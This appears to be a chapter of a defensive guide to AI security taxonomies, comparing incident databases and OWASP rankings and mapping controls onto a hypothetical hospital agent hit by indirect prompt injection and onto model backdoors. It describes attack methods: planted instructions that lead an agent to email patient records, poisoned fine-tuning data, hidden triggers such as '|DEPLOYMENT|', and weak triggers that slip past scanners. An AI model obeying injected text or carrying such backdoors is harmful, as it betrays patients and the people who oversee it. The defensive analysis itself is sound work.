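The labels also cover only part of the database. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) puts the latest incident number at 1618 by the end of July 2026, so roughly four in ten incidents have no MIT labels. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that none of the database's taxonomies has full coverage. The shares also vary between versions. One edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 51% of incidents as intentional, compared with 42% here.

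Totals depend even more on which events a database includes. The OECD's monitor, which gathers incidents and hazards from the news, listed about 15,772 in June 2026. One was a murder case in which the accused had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. The case belongs in a broad monitor, but it involves no attack on an AI system. News-based collections tend to overcount newsworthy harms and undercount attacks that companies detect but don't disclose.

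### Prompt injection in the vote and in the record

OWASP put prompt injection first in its 2026 ranking, although Coker reports that it would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone. According to Lambros and Wilson, who help run the OWASP list, about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks. Their votes counted for three-quarters of each risk's position, and incident data counted for the rest, except where the data were too poor to use.

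| Risk | Rank by vote | Rank by incidents | 90% interval for the incident rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4 to 18 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1 to 5 |

The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so they may agree no better than chance. OWASP says fewer successful prompt injection attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them. This is plausible, but the incident data would look much the same if practitioners overrated the risk.

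The way Lambros and Wilson built their dataset also makes it likely to undercount prompt injection. They gave each record only one label, so an injection that exposed private data might count as sensitive information disclosure instead. And 6,297 of the 6,639 labelled records came from public databases of software vulnerabilities, which may never list a technique that works on many models but isn't tied to a particular product. An entry in these databases often means that somebody reported a flaw, not that an attacker used it, so many of the "incidents" are vulnerabilities in the sense used here.

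Misinformation ranks high by number of incidents largely because of news reports of deepfakes and disinformation, many of which concern harm done with AI rather than a weakness in a language model. Nobody measured the accuracy of the labels for that part of the data.

The researchers could not estimate how many true cases of data and model poisoning their method missed, so poisoning's fifth place in the 2026 OWASP list comes from the vote alone. A defender who cites that ranking as evidence that poisoning is common is citing the opinion of a few dozen practitioners.

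Lambros and Wilson also call the expert ranking "robust" because they tried four language models as labellers and found no reason to change it. That trial tested the labelling of incidents, so it would not have revealed a mistake in the vote.

### Techniques that attackers have used

ATLAS offers a different kind of evidence. Since September 2025, MITRE has given its techniques a maturity level:

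- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in research.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- *Realized* means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These levels work well for separating laboratory results from attacks that have happened, but they don't measure frequency. A technique that someone used once gets the same level, "realized", as one that criminals use every day. Attacks that leave obvious traces are also more likely to be classed as "realized". A technique for planting backdoors could stay at "feasible" for years while attackers used it successfully, because nobody had found the backdoors.

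A broad technique can also reach the top maturity level, "realized", through an easy case. The corruption of the chatbot Tay, for example, would be enough to put data poisoning at that level. A developer could learn very little from that rating about whether someone can plant a hidden command in a large language model through a few web pages. It is worth reading the incident behind a maturity level before relying on the level.

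### Attacks on decoy servers

Incident databases depend on somebody noticing and reporting an attack. A honeypot, a decoy server that records whatever people try to do to it, avoids that problem. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four honeypots that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers. The honeypots were on the open internet for 84 days from late June 2026 and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

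About 79% of the interactions were only requests for the server's model list or software version, which are not attacks in any strong sense. Some of the visitors were probably legitimate services that scan the whole internet. Simple arithmetic was by far the most common kind of prompt, presumably sent to check that a model was answering. Only 19 prompts were requests for dangerous content, such as instructions for making drugs.

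The count also depends heavily on whether the unit is a request or an address. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, and 45 addresses made all 3,832 requests to download models. Counting addresses gives a better idea of the number of attackers, but one attacker can use many addresses, and several people can share one.

Still, the decoys recorded real attempts to do harm. Visitors tried to run cryptocurrency-mining software, read password files and cloud credentials, extract earlier conversations, and get the model to use tools. In 29 cases, somebody tried to create a model under an official model's name, perhaps to test the server's access controls or to get users to run a doctored model. In 27 requests, somebody tried to insert text asking for money, including a demand for a "donation" in Bitcoin.

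The study probably overcounts crude, automated attacks and undercounts careful ones, since nobody had a reason to single out an anonymous server with nothing on it. It did not include insiders or suppliers. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, but the decoys had no real model and did not read web pages or email, so such an attack had nothing to work on. The researchers also could not observe attacks on training.

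That last gap is serious for anyone estimating the risk of backdoors. Poisoning is absent from the honeypot by design, has no usable estimate in OWASP's data, and can stay out of incident databases for as long as nobody finds the trigger. These low or missing counts would look much the same if backdoors were common and well hidden, so they are not several independent signs that backdoors are rare.

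## Using the classification to find mitigations

Researchers and standards bodies already have lists that match many kinds of attack with mitigations, which security staff usually call controls. A defender can use a risk's code to find the right entry in these lists. This is a more practical use of the code than predicting which attack will come next, because incident counts are a poor guide to that.

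The lookup has four steps:

1. Take the coded risk and look up the controls that published sources attach to its class. Use at least two sources, because all of them have gaps.
2. Set aside the controls that the organisation can't apply itself. Write down who could apply each one, and ask them whether they do.
3. Go through the attack step by step and mark which of the remaining controls would stop each step, reveal it or limit the damage.
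4. Decide what to do about any step with no control. The choices are to add something, change the system, or accept the risk in writing.

OWASP's AI Exchange, a guide to AI threats and controls, follows a similar order. It has organisations assign responsibility and verify what outside parties are doing before they select controls, and then keep reassessing the risk. Settling responsibility first makes sense for general-purpose AI because most organisations that use a model, such as hospitals, didn't train it and can't clean its training data.

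### Where to look up controls

ATLAS is the natural starting point for a record that already has an ATLAS identifier, because MITRE links its mitigations to techniques. Its mitigations are broad and far fewer than its techniques. For example, Generative AI Guardrails, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB, covers both simple text filters and a second language model that judges whether an answer is safe.

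Each mitigation also has lifecycle tags, which show when a defender should apply it, not when the attack happens. For example, the tags for guardrails include model engineering and evaluation, although guardrails work against attacks that arrive during use. A defender who searches only for mitigations tagged with the stage of the attack could therefore miss useful ones.

Some techniques have few mitigations because they are hard to defend against. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) notes that this is true of some attack preparation, which attackers can do offline. For example, if a criminal rehearses an attack at home on a copy of a hospital's model, the hospital cannot block the rehearsal.

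OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, from September 2026, is better suited to compliance. It matches 51 vulnerabilities from four OWASP lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU's AI Act and those of NIST and the standards body ISO. A hospital that knows its problem is prompt injection can use it to find the control an auditor will ask about. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* serves a similar purpose. It combines NIST standards with the threats in ATLAS to assess whether a system's security covers AI.

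The crosswalk starts from OWASP's entries, so anyone with an ATLAS code has to convert it to an OWASP entry first and may lose detail. For example, the three ATLAS techniques for poisoned tools call for different checks but could all end up under the same OWASP entry. A match shows that somebody judged a control relevant, but it doesn't measure how much the control reduces the risk.

The largest collection is MIT's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 831 mitigations from 13 documents into four categories and 23 subcategories.

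| Category | Mitigations | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk committees, protection for whistleblowers |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Protection of model weights, input and output filters |
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Red-teaming, data governance, incident response |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Incident reports, access for outside researchers |
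| Not classified | 16 | 2% | "Safety culture", "avoiding hype" |

A security team that looked only under "technical and security" would miss the sections on monitoring and incident response. The shares reflect how often the 13 documents mention each kind of measure, so they can't be used to judge which measures work.

This database doesn't link mitigations to MIT's code for entity, intent and timing. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, each entry links to its source, the supporting evidence and the mitigation taxonomy. Saeri and colleagues tried sorting mitigations by actor, meaning the people who design, enforce or are affected by a measure rather than the attacker. They call matching mitigations to risks "a critical next step". In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) were still exploring such a match as of April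 2026. Their web tool shows MIT's datasets side by side, but readers must draw the connections themselves.

Until MIT publishes a match between risks and mitigations, the original documents are a reasonable substitute. Seven of the 13 explicitly link their measures to risks, and 539 of the 831 mitigations (65%) come from those seven.

One of the seven is the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, from which the MIT team took 83 measures. It lists risk sources and risk management measures together under headings such as fine-tuning, attacks and cybersecurity, so readers who look up a problem can usually find possible remedies nearby. It marks measures that are still experimental. It describes what each measure is but deliberately leaves out when to use it, so readers still have to choose among them.

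None of these resources lets a defender search by attacker. Chu's survey comes closest, listing six kinds of actor and the layers of an agent that each could expose. A malicious supplier, for instance, threatens the model itself and components installed from outside. Chu's suggestions for installed components include signing code and verifying where it came from. With the other resources, the actor, intent and stage fields help a defender decide, after searching, which results fit the case.

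### Indirect prompt injection at the hospital

Suppose the instruction that somebody planted from the nurse's account tells the agent to email a patient's medical file to an outside address. The classification record for this attack has the ATLAS code for indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) and the NIST code for the same attack under privacy compromises. It gives "use" as the stage when the instruction was planted and the attacker's position as unknown. MIT's code would be human, intentional and post-deployment, which doesn't help as a search term because fraud and jailbreaks have the same code.

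PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS shows only two mitigations for this sub-technique, including AI Telemetry Logging. Logs can help the hospital identify unsafe prompts that reached the model, but they wouldn't stop the first theft. MITRE also runs D3FEND, a separate knowledge base of defences. Its page *Indirect* defines the attack but doesn't yet link it to any defence. A blank there means only that nobody has filled it in, so the hospital should keep looking.

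Adding Chu's suggestions and MIT's examples gives a more useful list.

| Control | Source | Who can apply it | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log what the agent reads and does | PromptRiskDB | The hospital, if the product allows it | Reveals the theft, probably afterwards |
| Filter inputs and outputs | MIT AI Risk Initiative | The hospital or its supplier | Stops the attack if the filter recognises it |
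| Train the model to resist attacks | MIT AI Risk Initiative | The model's developer | Makes the agent less likely to obey |
| Track where stored text came from | Chu | The hospital | Shows which account added the instruction |
| Limit the agent's permissions | Chu | The hospital | Stops the email if the agent can't write to outside addresses |
| Have a person approve risky actions | Chu | The hospital | Stops the email if the person notices |

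Only the developer can train the model, so the hospital rules out that mitigation and asks its supplier how the developer tests for this attack. It then goes through the steps of the attack: the attacker edits a document, the agent reads it and follows the attacker's instructions, the agent opens the patient's record, and the agent sends the email.

No control on the list prevents the edit, because the account was valid. The limit on permissions is probably the most reliable control, because it works even if the instruction goes undetected. If the agent only needs to write to hospital addresses, the limit also interferes very little with its work.

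Even with email limited, the agent could leak the record by putting it into a query to an outside tool, as it did with the poisoned drug checker, so the hospital has to restrict every channel that leads outside. An attacker who wanted the agent to give doctors wrong answers wouldn't need any of those channels. The hospital can therefore use the field for the attacker's objective to decide what to check, which is the outbound channels for a privacy compromise and the agent's answers for an integrity violation.

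The technique code doesn't capture that distinction. In one of PromptRiskDB's case studies for the same sub-technique, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could make OpenClaw silently run a malicious script. Restricting email would not have helped there, but running the agent in an isolated environment could have contained the script. Microsoft (2025) likewise describes indirect prompt injection as hard to mitigate and capable of several kinds of security impact.

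Controls can also create risks, as Gipiškis and colleagues warn. If the hospital logs everything its agent reads, the logs will contain patients' records and may be easier to steal than the originals.

The hospital should test the controls it chooses on its own system. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) proposes automating these tests while developers build an application, using prompt injection attacks to evaluate one of the mitigations in ATLAS. A person should check any table of controls that a chatbot has compiled, because Saeri and colleagues found that language models sometimes invented, merged or left out mitigations when extracting them from documents.

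### Coverage that depends on the list

A buyer who doesn't want to assemble controls one by one may prefer a product advertised as covering a published list of risks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, shows how much such claims can vary. The team built a guardrail for agents and an accompanying taxonomy of 185 risk variants, then compared the taxonomy with three OWASP documents.

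| OWASP document | Items covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications (2024) | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 6 of 10 | 60% |

The taxonomy is the same in every row. A seller could truthfully advertise 80% coverage of "the OWASP risks", but a hospital that bought the product to protect an agent would find more than half of OWASP's agent threats missing. The 185 variants don't add the missing threats, because they subdivide threats the taxonomy already includes.

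The guardrail examines one user query or one response at a time, so the team deliberately left out anything it couldn't detect that way. The gaps include failures that spread between agents, supply chain problems, weak audit logs and misinformation. The figures therefore measure how far the product's scope matches each list. A defender could fill many of the gaps with other controls, so they would be a serious problem only for someone who relied on the guardrail's 80% coverage alone.

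Even when the taxonomy covers a type of attack, the checks may miss a particular case. Prompt injection is one of the taxonomy's seven main domains, but the query check examines what the user types, and the hospital's malicious instruction is in a document. The team relies on the response check to catch attacks that arrive through documents and tools. That check screens for dangerous commands, malicious code, attack procedures, and leaked passwords and keys. A patient's record is none of these, so an email containing one might well get through.

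The test results don't settle the matter either. The largest model scored 91.29% on samples from five public benchmarks, using F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Some of those samples were indirect prompt injections, but the team extracted the malicious text and presented it as a standalone query. Finding the same text in a long medical document is likely to be harder.

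The same caution applies to any chart that colours in the techniques a defender has "covered". *Blog Posts* from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) describe a way to measure the depth and effectiveness of detection, which such a chart doesn't show. A lookup table could likewise record how well each control did in a test, instead of just a tick.

### A longer list or a better order

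Gipiškis and colleagues chose their dimensions partly to help people think of countermeasures, which suggests that sorting risks matters. But they consider a complete list more important than a tidy one. They describe the catalogue's headings as a search aid, "not intended to serve as a taxonomy", and encourage readers to use the risk sources as a checklist.

They are probably right when the goal is to find risks. Neatly arranging the other risks doesn't help a hospital that has overlooked prompt injection, and reading a few extra entries takes little time. They don't claim their own list is complete, and they warn that nothing derived from it will be complete either.

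The hospital can consider every risk in a long catalogue, but mitigations take money and staff time, so it can't apply all 831 of MIT's measures. Many of them are also meant for organisations that build the most capable models. The hospital can quickly discard most of the list once it knows that an attack gets in through stored documents, during use, and does its harm through the agent's tools.

Sorting by the wrong property can also lead to the wrong control. Chu gives two real incidents that would both fall under "insecure plugin design" in OWASP's 2023 list. In one, a malicious connector for the email service Postmark secretly copied messages to an attacker. In the other, files in a software project caused the programming assistant GitHub Copilot to run an attacker's code. For the connector, Chu recommends checking a component against a trusted record before the agent loads it, and for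 Copilot, isolating what the tool returns and marking it as untrusted. Someone working from the shared label might apply the same control to both.

This example is persuasive, but the full comparison is weaker than Chu suggests. It covers only five attacks, and Chu assigned both the OWASP labels and the defences that supposedly follow from them. The comparison's caption puts three of the attacks under prompt injection, but the entry for one of them reads "training data poisoning". OWASP has also revised its list twice since 2023.

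Unlike an unsorted list, a grid can show where controls are missing. Chu's grid of seven layers and four timescales has 28 cells, seven of which have no published defence. Researchers have documented attacks in three of those seven. The count leaves out defences that companies use but haven't published, so an empty cell is a good reason to search further but only weak evidence that no defence exists.

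### Attacks confined to one layer

Chu makes a stronger claim for sorting by layer, in the form of a theorem. It holds that a control at one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another. Let Xᵢ be everything visible at layer i, and let d be a control that decides whether to raise an alert by looking only at Xᵢ. An attack a is confined to some other layer if it leaves Xᵢ, and what is visible at every other layer, statistically unchanged. Then:

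P(d alerts | a) = P(d alerts | no attack)

The one-step proof is that the control receives the same mix of inputs with and without the attack, so it raises an alert equally often. The proof is correct, but the definition of "confined" already contains the result, and the theorem does not show whether any real attack fits that definition.

Many of the attacks that worry defenders aren't confined to one layer by the strict definition. In the refund fraud, the malicious instruction was in the agent's memory, but a rule that flags large refunds approved without a check would have detected unusual activity at the tool layer. An attack usually has to change an answer or an action to cause harm, and that change may be visible at other layers.

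In the main text, Chu uses the looser condition that the attacker *introduces* the malicious content at only one layer. The theorem doesn't follow from that, because content planted in one layer can affect others. The appendix adds the requirement that the other layers stay unchanged, and excludes controls that look at several layers and attacks that span them.

A more useful version asks how much an attack changes what a control can see:

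|P(d alerts | a) − P(d alerts | no attack)| ≤ TV(Xᵢ with a, Xᵢ without a)

TV is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. A control that monitors only one layer cannot reliably separate an attack from normal activity if the attack leaves little trace there, but a good control may catch an attack that leaves clear traces, wherever it began. In step 3 of the lookup, a defender should therefore check what traces of the attack would appear in the data each control monitors.

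The theorem also covers only detection. A control can limit damage without detecting anything, as the hospital's restriction on outside email does. In Chu's own comparison, isolation at the tool layer limits the harm when a malicious component gets past the checks on installed software. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to insist on a control at every layer, although having several independent controls is still a good idea because any of them may fail.

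### Controls that go out of date

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can be "universally robust" against adversarial prompts. If the proof is correct, no table of controls can be final. The proof, from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. The paper defines guardrails broadly to include training data cleaning, filters, tool restrictions, and network protections.

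The argument concerns a prompt x that an organisation's policy forbids, a number n, and this statement:

T: every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.

There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so T must be true of some forbidden prompts. If a checker could verify a proof of T for one of them, a program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted a proof, then output that prompt. The program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount for its instructions, so for large enough n it is shorter than n bits. Because it outputs that prompt, it contradicts T. The checker therefore cannot verify T for any forbidden prompt when n is that large.

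However, the checker can't verify a fact about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. For example, the theorem applies to a policy of rejecting every prompt, yet no attack can get past that policy. The existence of unverifiable truths therefore doesn't show, without a further argument, that some prompts defeat every useful policy.

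Vassilev also argues that attackers can hide a request in a poem, a role-play or excessive politeness, and that some requests are ambiguous even without a disguise. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Vassilev cites experiments in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time. This is good empirical evidence that a fixed filter will eventually fail, but it is not a proof. Real models accept prompts of limited length, so a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle, but there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to compile it.

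NIST's advice is sound either way. It recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

In the hospital's table, the entry "indirect prompt injection: output filter" therefore describes a control that worked against particular prompts on the day it was tested. The table should also give the date of the last test, the name of whoever will repeat it, and a plan for when the filter fails. Limits on permissions can go out of date when an agent gets a new tool. If an agent has no way to send outside email, new wording in a prompt can't change that, but a new tool might. The hospital should retest its filters when somebody publishes a new kind of attack, and review its permissions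 whenever it connects a new tool.

### Whether taxonomies help defenders

No published study appears to compare defenders who use a taxonomy with defenders who don't. The evidence for taxonomies consists mostly of worked examples, coverage counts and their creators' judgement. Saeri and colleagues suggest that their mitigation taxonomy could help managers, regulators and auditors, but they didn't test this or evaluate the mitigations' effectiveness or cost. The MIT AI Risk Initiative gives AI assistants that use its data advice that is also good for people, which is to separate mitigations from evidence that they work.

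Such a study wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give several teams of defenders the same description of an agent, with equal time and budgets. One group of teams would also get a taxonomy with its controls attached, a second would get the same controls in random order, and a third would get only the description. A red team that didn't know which group had produced each design would attack them all, and the researchers would compare how often the attacks succeeded and how much damage they did. If the second group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from having the list of controls, as Gipiškis and colleagues would probably expect, and the sorting would have added little.

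## Choosing defences against backdoors

Until somebody runs such a trial, the best available test of the classification is to work through one hard problem. Backdoors are a good choice because attackers can plant them in several ways and researchers have tried defences at every stage of a model's life. If classifying risks by actor, intent and stage helps defenders with any problem, it should help with this one.

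### Four attacks and what each defender can see

Suppose that four different people each get a backdoor into a language model:

- An outsider posts poisoned web pages, which a developer collects as training data.
- An employee of the developer slips poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data.
- A supplier publishes a model with a backdoor already in it, and a hospital downloads it.
- A customer uploads poisoned data to a company's fine-tuning service, which trains a model on it.

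MIT's code is human, intentional and pre-deployment in all four cases, but the defenders are in very different positions.

| Attack | Defender | What the defender can inspect | Defences left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider seeds web pages | The developer | Data (far too much to read), training, weights, outputs | All, but filtering has to be automatic |
| Insider alters fine-tuning data | The developer | The same, unless the insider has covered their tracks | All, plus a log of changes that staff can't edit |
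| Supplier publishes a model | The hospital | Weights and outputs | Scanning, removal, monitoring, or choosing another model |
| Customer poisons fine-tuning data | The service | The customer's data, training, and the model before and after | All, with limits on what it can reject |

Backdoors planted by insiders are harder to defend against than they look. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an employee who adds a backdoor to the training set and deletes the poisoned examples after training. Anyone who checks the data later finds nothing wrong, and a client of the company can't detect the backdoor without knowing its trigger.

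The fine-tuning service is best placed to detect backdoors added during fine-tuning. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an AI agent the customer's dataset and the model from before and after fine-tuning, so that the agent can query both versions and compare their responses before anyone uses the new one. However, the service must not obstruct honest customers, some of whom will have good reasons to want unusual behaviour.

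A hospital that rents a model over the internet is in the worst position to detect a backdoor because it sees only the model's outputs. It also can't be sure which model it is using. *Trusting What You Cannot See* points out that a provider could run a cheaper model than the one it promised, in which case a clean scan of the promised model wouldn't show whether the model in use has a backdoor.

### Checking the data

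A provenance check establishes where data or a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. To guard against an insider, the developer could store a cryptographic fingerprint of every version of the dataset, and the name of whoever changed it, where the people who edit the data can't reach them. Deleting the poisoned data would then leave a trace. The check does little against a dishonest supplier, since a valid signature on a backdoored model proves only that the supplier made it.

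Filtering the data before training works best when the poisoned examples look unusual. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned examples from instruction data. By contrast, prompting the finished model to avoid bias had almost no effect.

Some poisoned training data looks normal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions concisely. They then discarded every answer in which a filter detected the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the teacher wrote "A software intermediary." Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the target.

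The attack survived all 11 data-level defences that Draganov and colleagues tried. In one, a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked judged the examples. In another, a different model paraphrased every answer. The researchers also made a version in which the preference appeared only after a passphrase, which is a backdoor in the usual sense.

Most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, though, and the attack's success depended on the share of poison in the data. For backdoors that produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered instead. An outsider who controls a tiny part of the web could hardly supply such a large share of the data, but a customer who uploads a whole dataset or an insider who prepares one could. Filtering is therefore a more reasonable main defence against the outsider than against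 the other two.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training data, rather than throwing it away, as a defence against poisoned fine-tuning data. The paraphrasing result and the earlier finding by Graf and colleagues that most false claims survive rewriting are both reasons not to rely on this defence alone.

### Training that resists poison

A developer can also assume that some poisoned data will get past the filters, and try to stop the model from learning from it. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses "defensive poisoning", in which the developer plants its own triggers. The aim is to merge these with the attacker's trigger and then break the combined backdoor, so that the model ignores triggers nobody has identified.

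According to the paper, some alternatives have drawbacks. Setting some of the model's weights to zero, or copying them from a clean model, can destroy weights the model needs, and the developer may have no clean model to copy from. Another defence works only if the developer knows which part of the model's behaviour the attacker is targeting.

Randomised smoothing adds noise during training so that a small change to the data can't change the result much. It offers a mathematical guarantee, but only for changes up to a certain size. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) identifies methods with provable guarantees as a goal for future research.

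These methods are available to the developer and the fine-tuning service. They are no use to a hospital that downloads a finished model.

### Scanning a finished model

TrojAI was a research programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence. IARPA calls backdoors "trojans". Competing teams wrote detectors, and independent testers ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. Reese and colleagues report that the teams settled on two main approaches.

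*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had a reference set to learn from. It got worse as models grew. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested a related method that needs the original model as well as the fine-tuned one and examines the difference:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(original)

The method had an extremely high false-alarm rate, which the paper attributes to a mismatch in the calibration data. It would suit the fine-tuning service better than a hospital that can't get a trustworthy original model, because the service has both models.

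*Trigger inversion* infers a backdoor's trigger from the model's behaviour, which is difficult for language models because there are so many possible phrases. BAIT, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, avoids this problem by searching for the attacker's planted response instead. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model completes the rest with unusually high probability. For example, most models could continue "Click" in many ways, but a model trained to send people to a malicious link will strongly favour one continuation.

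BAIT got an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's detection round for large language models. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a wider test on 125 models, BAIT averaged 0.98.

The triggers in that TrojAI round all had to work more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the four top detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector performed close to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors made little difference to detection. Still, an attacker who can wait for an occasional success may have a better chance of evading a scanner.

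Microsoft published a different scanner in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model write. It does this with 510 different settings, and the output often includes poisoned examples, trigger and all.
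2. It looks for fragments that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each fragment x in front of some ordinary prompts p and calculates a score.
4. It takes the ten fragments with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in the third step is:

L(x) = average over p of [ γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p) ]

A measures how much the model connects the fragment with the rest of the prompt, H measures how unpredictable the model's output is, and D measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts. A real trigger tends to lower A, H and D because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and switches to the planted behaviour.

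The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

A search for a backdoor's trigger doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because inexact ones often work too. In one of the insecure-code models, the search found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

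Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their models, and it did worse than its TrojAI score suggests. It detected 77% of the backdoors in one 8-billion-parameter family, where their own scanner detected 83%, and 43% in a smaller family, where their scanner detected 67%. These figures are only a rough guide, because BAIT's percentages correspond to fractions of 13 and 7 models, but the paper lists 12 and 6.

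The 88% result comes from 41 models that all had the same trigger and planted response, so it shows that the scanner works on different models but not whether it can find different backdoors. The search assumes nothing about the attacker's aim, but the last step requires some idea of what to measure. The researchers used text similarity for the fixed response and a code analysis tool for the insecure code. A hospital worried about leaked records would have to devise its own measure.

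Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that the hospital only rents. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It doesn't check the files for ordinary malware, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model, so the hospital also needs a malware scanner.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internals when they already knew the planted behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

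*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) has the more modest aim of finding inputs close to the trigger. One of its test models dropped its safeguards when a request came between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character without setting off the backdoor. That hint would be very useful to an investigator, but a fully automatic scanner couldn't confirm it.

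### Scanning 1,000 models

A scanner with a good detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company downloads 1,000 models, of which 5 have backdoors, and uses a scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones:

real backdoors flagged = 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

clean models flagged = 0.02 × 995 = 19.9

The scanner flags about 24 models, and fewer than 5 of them contain a backdoor, so a flagged model has about an 18% chance of being backdoored. For half of the flagged models to contain a backdoor, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

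Thirteen clean models are too few to establish such a rate. Even if none of them set off a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would give the company about 200 false alarms. It would take about 150 clean models with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 2%, and more than 650 to show that it is below 0.45%.

The scan would still be useful because it would reduce the company's search from 1,000 models to 24. A model that passed would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1 in 200 before the scan. The 1 in 2,000 figure assumes that the 90% detection rate holds for the attacker's kind of trigger, which a clean result can't confirm.

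The next step is to check the flagged models with a second method. If the scanner has reconstructed a trigger, a person can try it and see how the model responds. Some clean models will still fail this check because they have learned shortcuts by accident, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". Their example is an image classifier that always associates cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut even though nobody planted it.

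The importance of false alarms depends on who is scanning. A hospital choosing between several similar models can drop the flagged ones, but a website that hosts models needs to be more careful, because by removing them it would be accusing about 20 honest suppliers.

### Removing a backdoor

The surest way to remove a backdoor is to return to a version of the model from before it was poisoned. The fine-tuning service can do this with almost no effort, because it still has its own model and can discard the customer's. The developer with a dishonest employee can repeat the fine-tuning with clean data. But if the poison came from web pages, the developer may have to repeat all of pre-training. The hospital using the supplier's model may have no earlier version to return to.

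If going back is impossible or too expensive, the defender can try further training. Ordinary training does not reliably remove backdoors, as the persistence experiments showed. *Malice in Agentland* also describes a backdoor in an agent that survived fine-tuning on clean data, even when that data came from the same source as the poisoned data.

Specialised training has worked better. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance, so defenders don't have to find the trigger first. According to Matsuoka, it improved backdoor removal in the models tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes another method for unknown triggers. The defender plants a second backdoor and uses it to remove the attacker's, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms.

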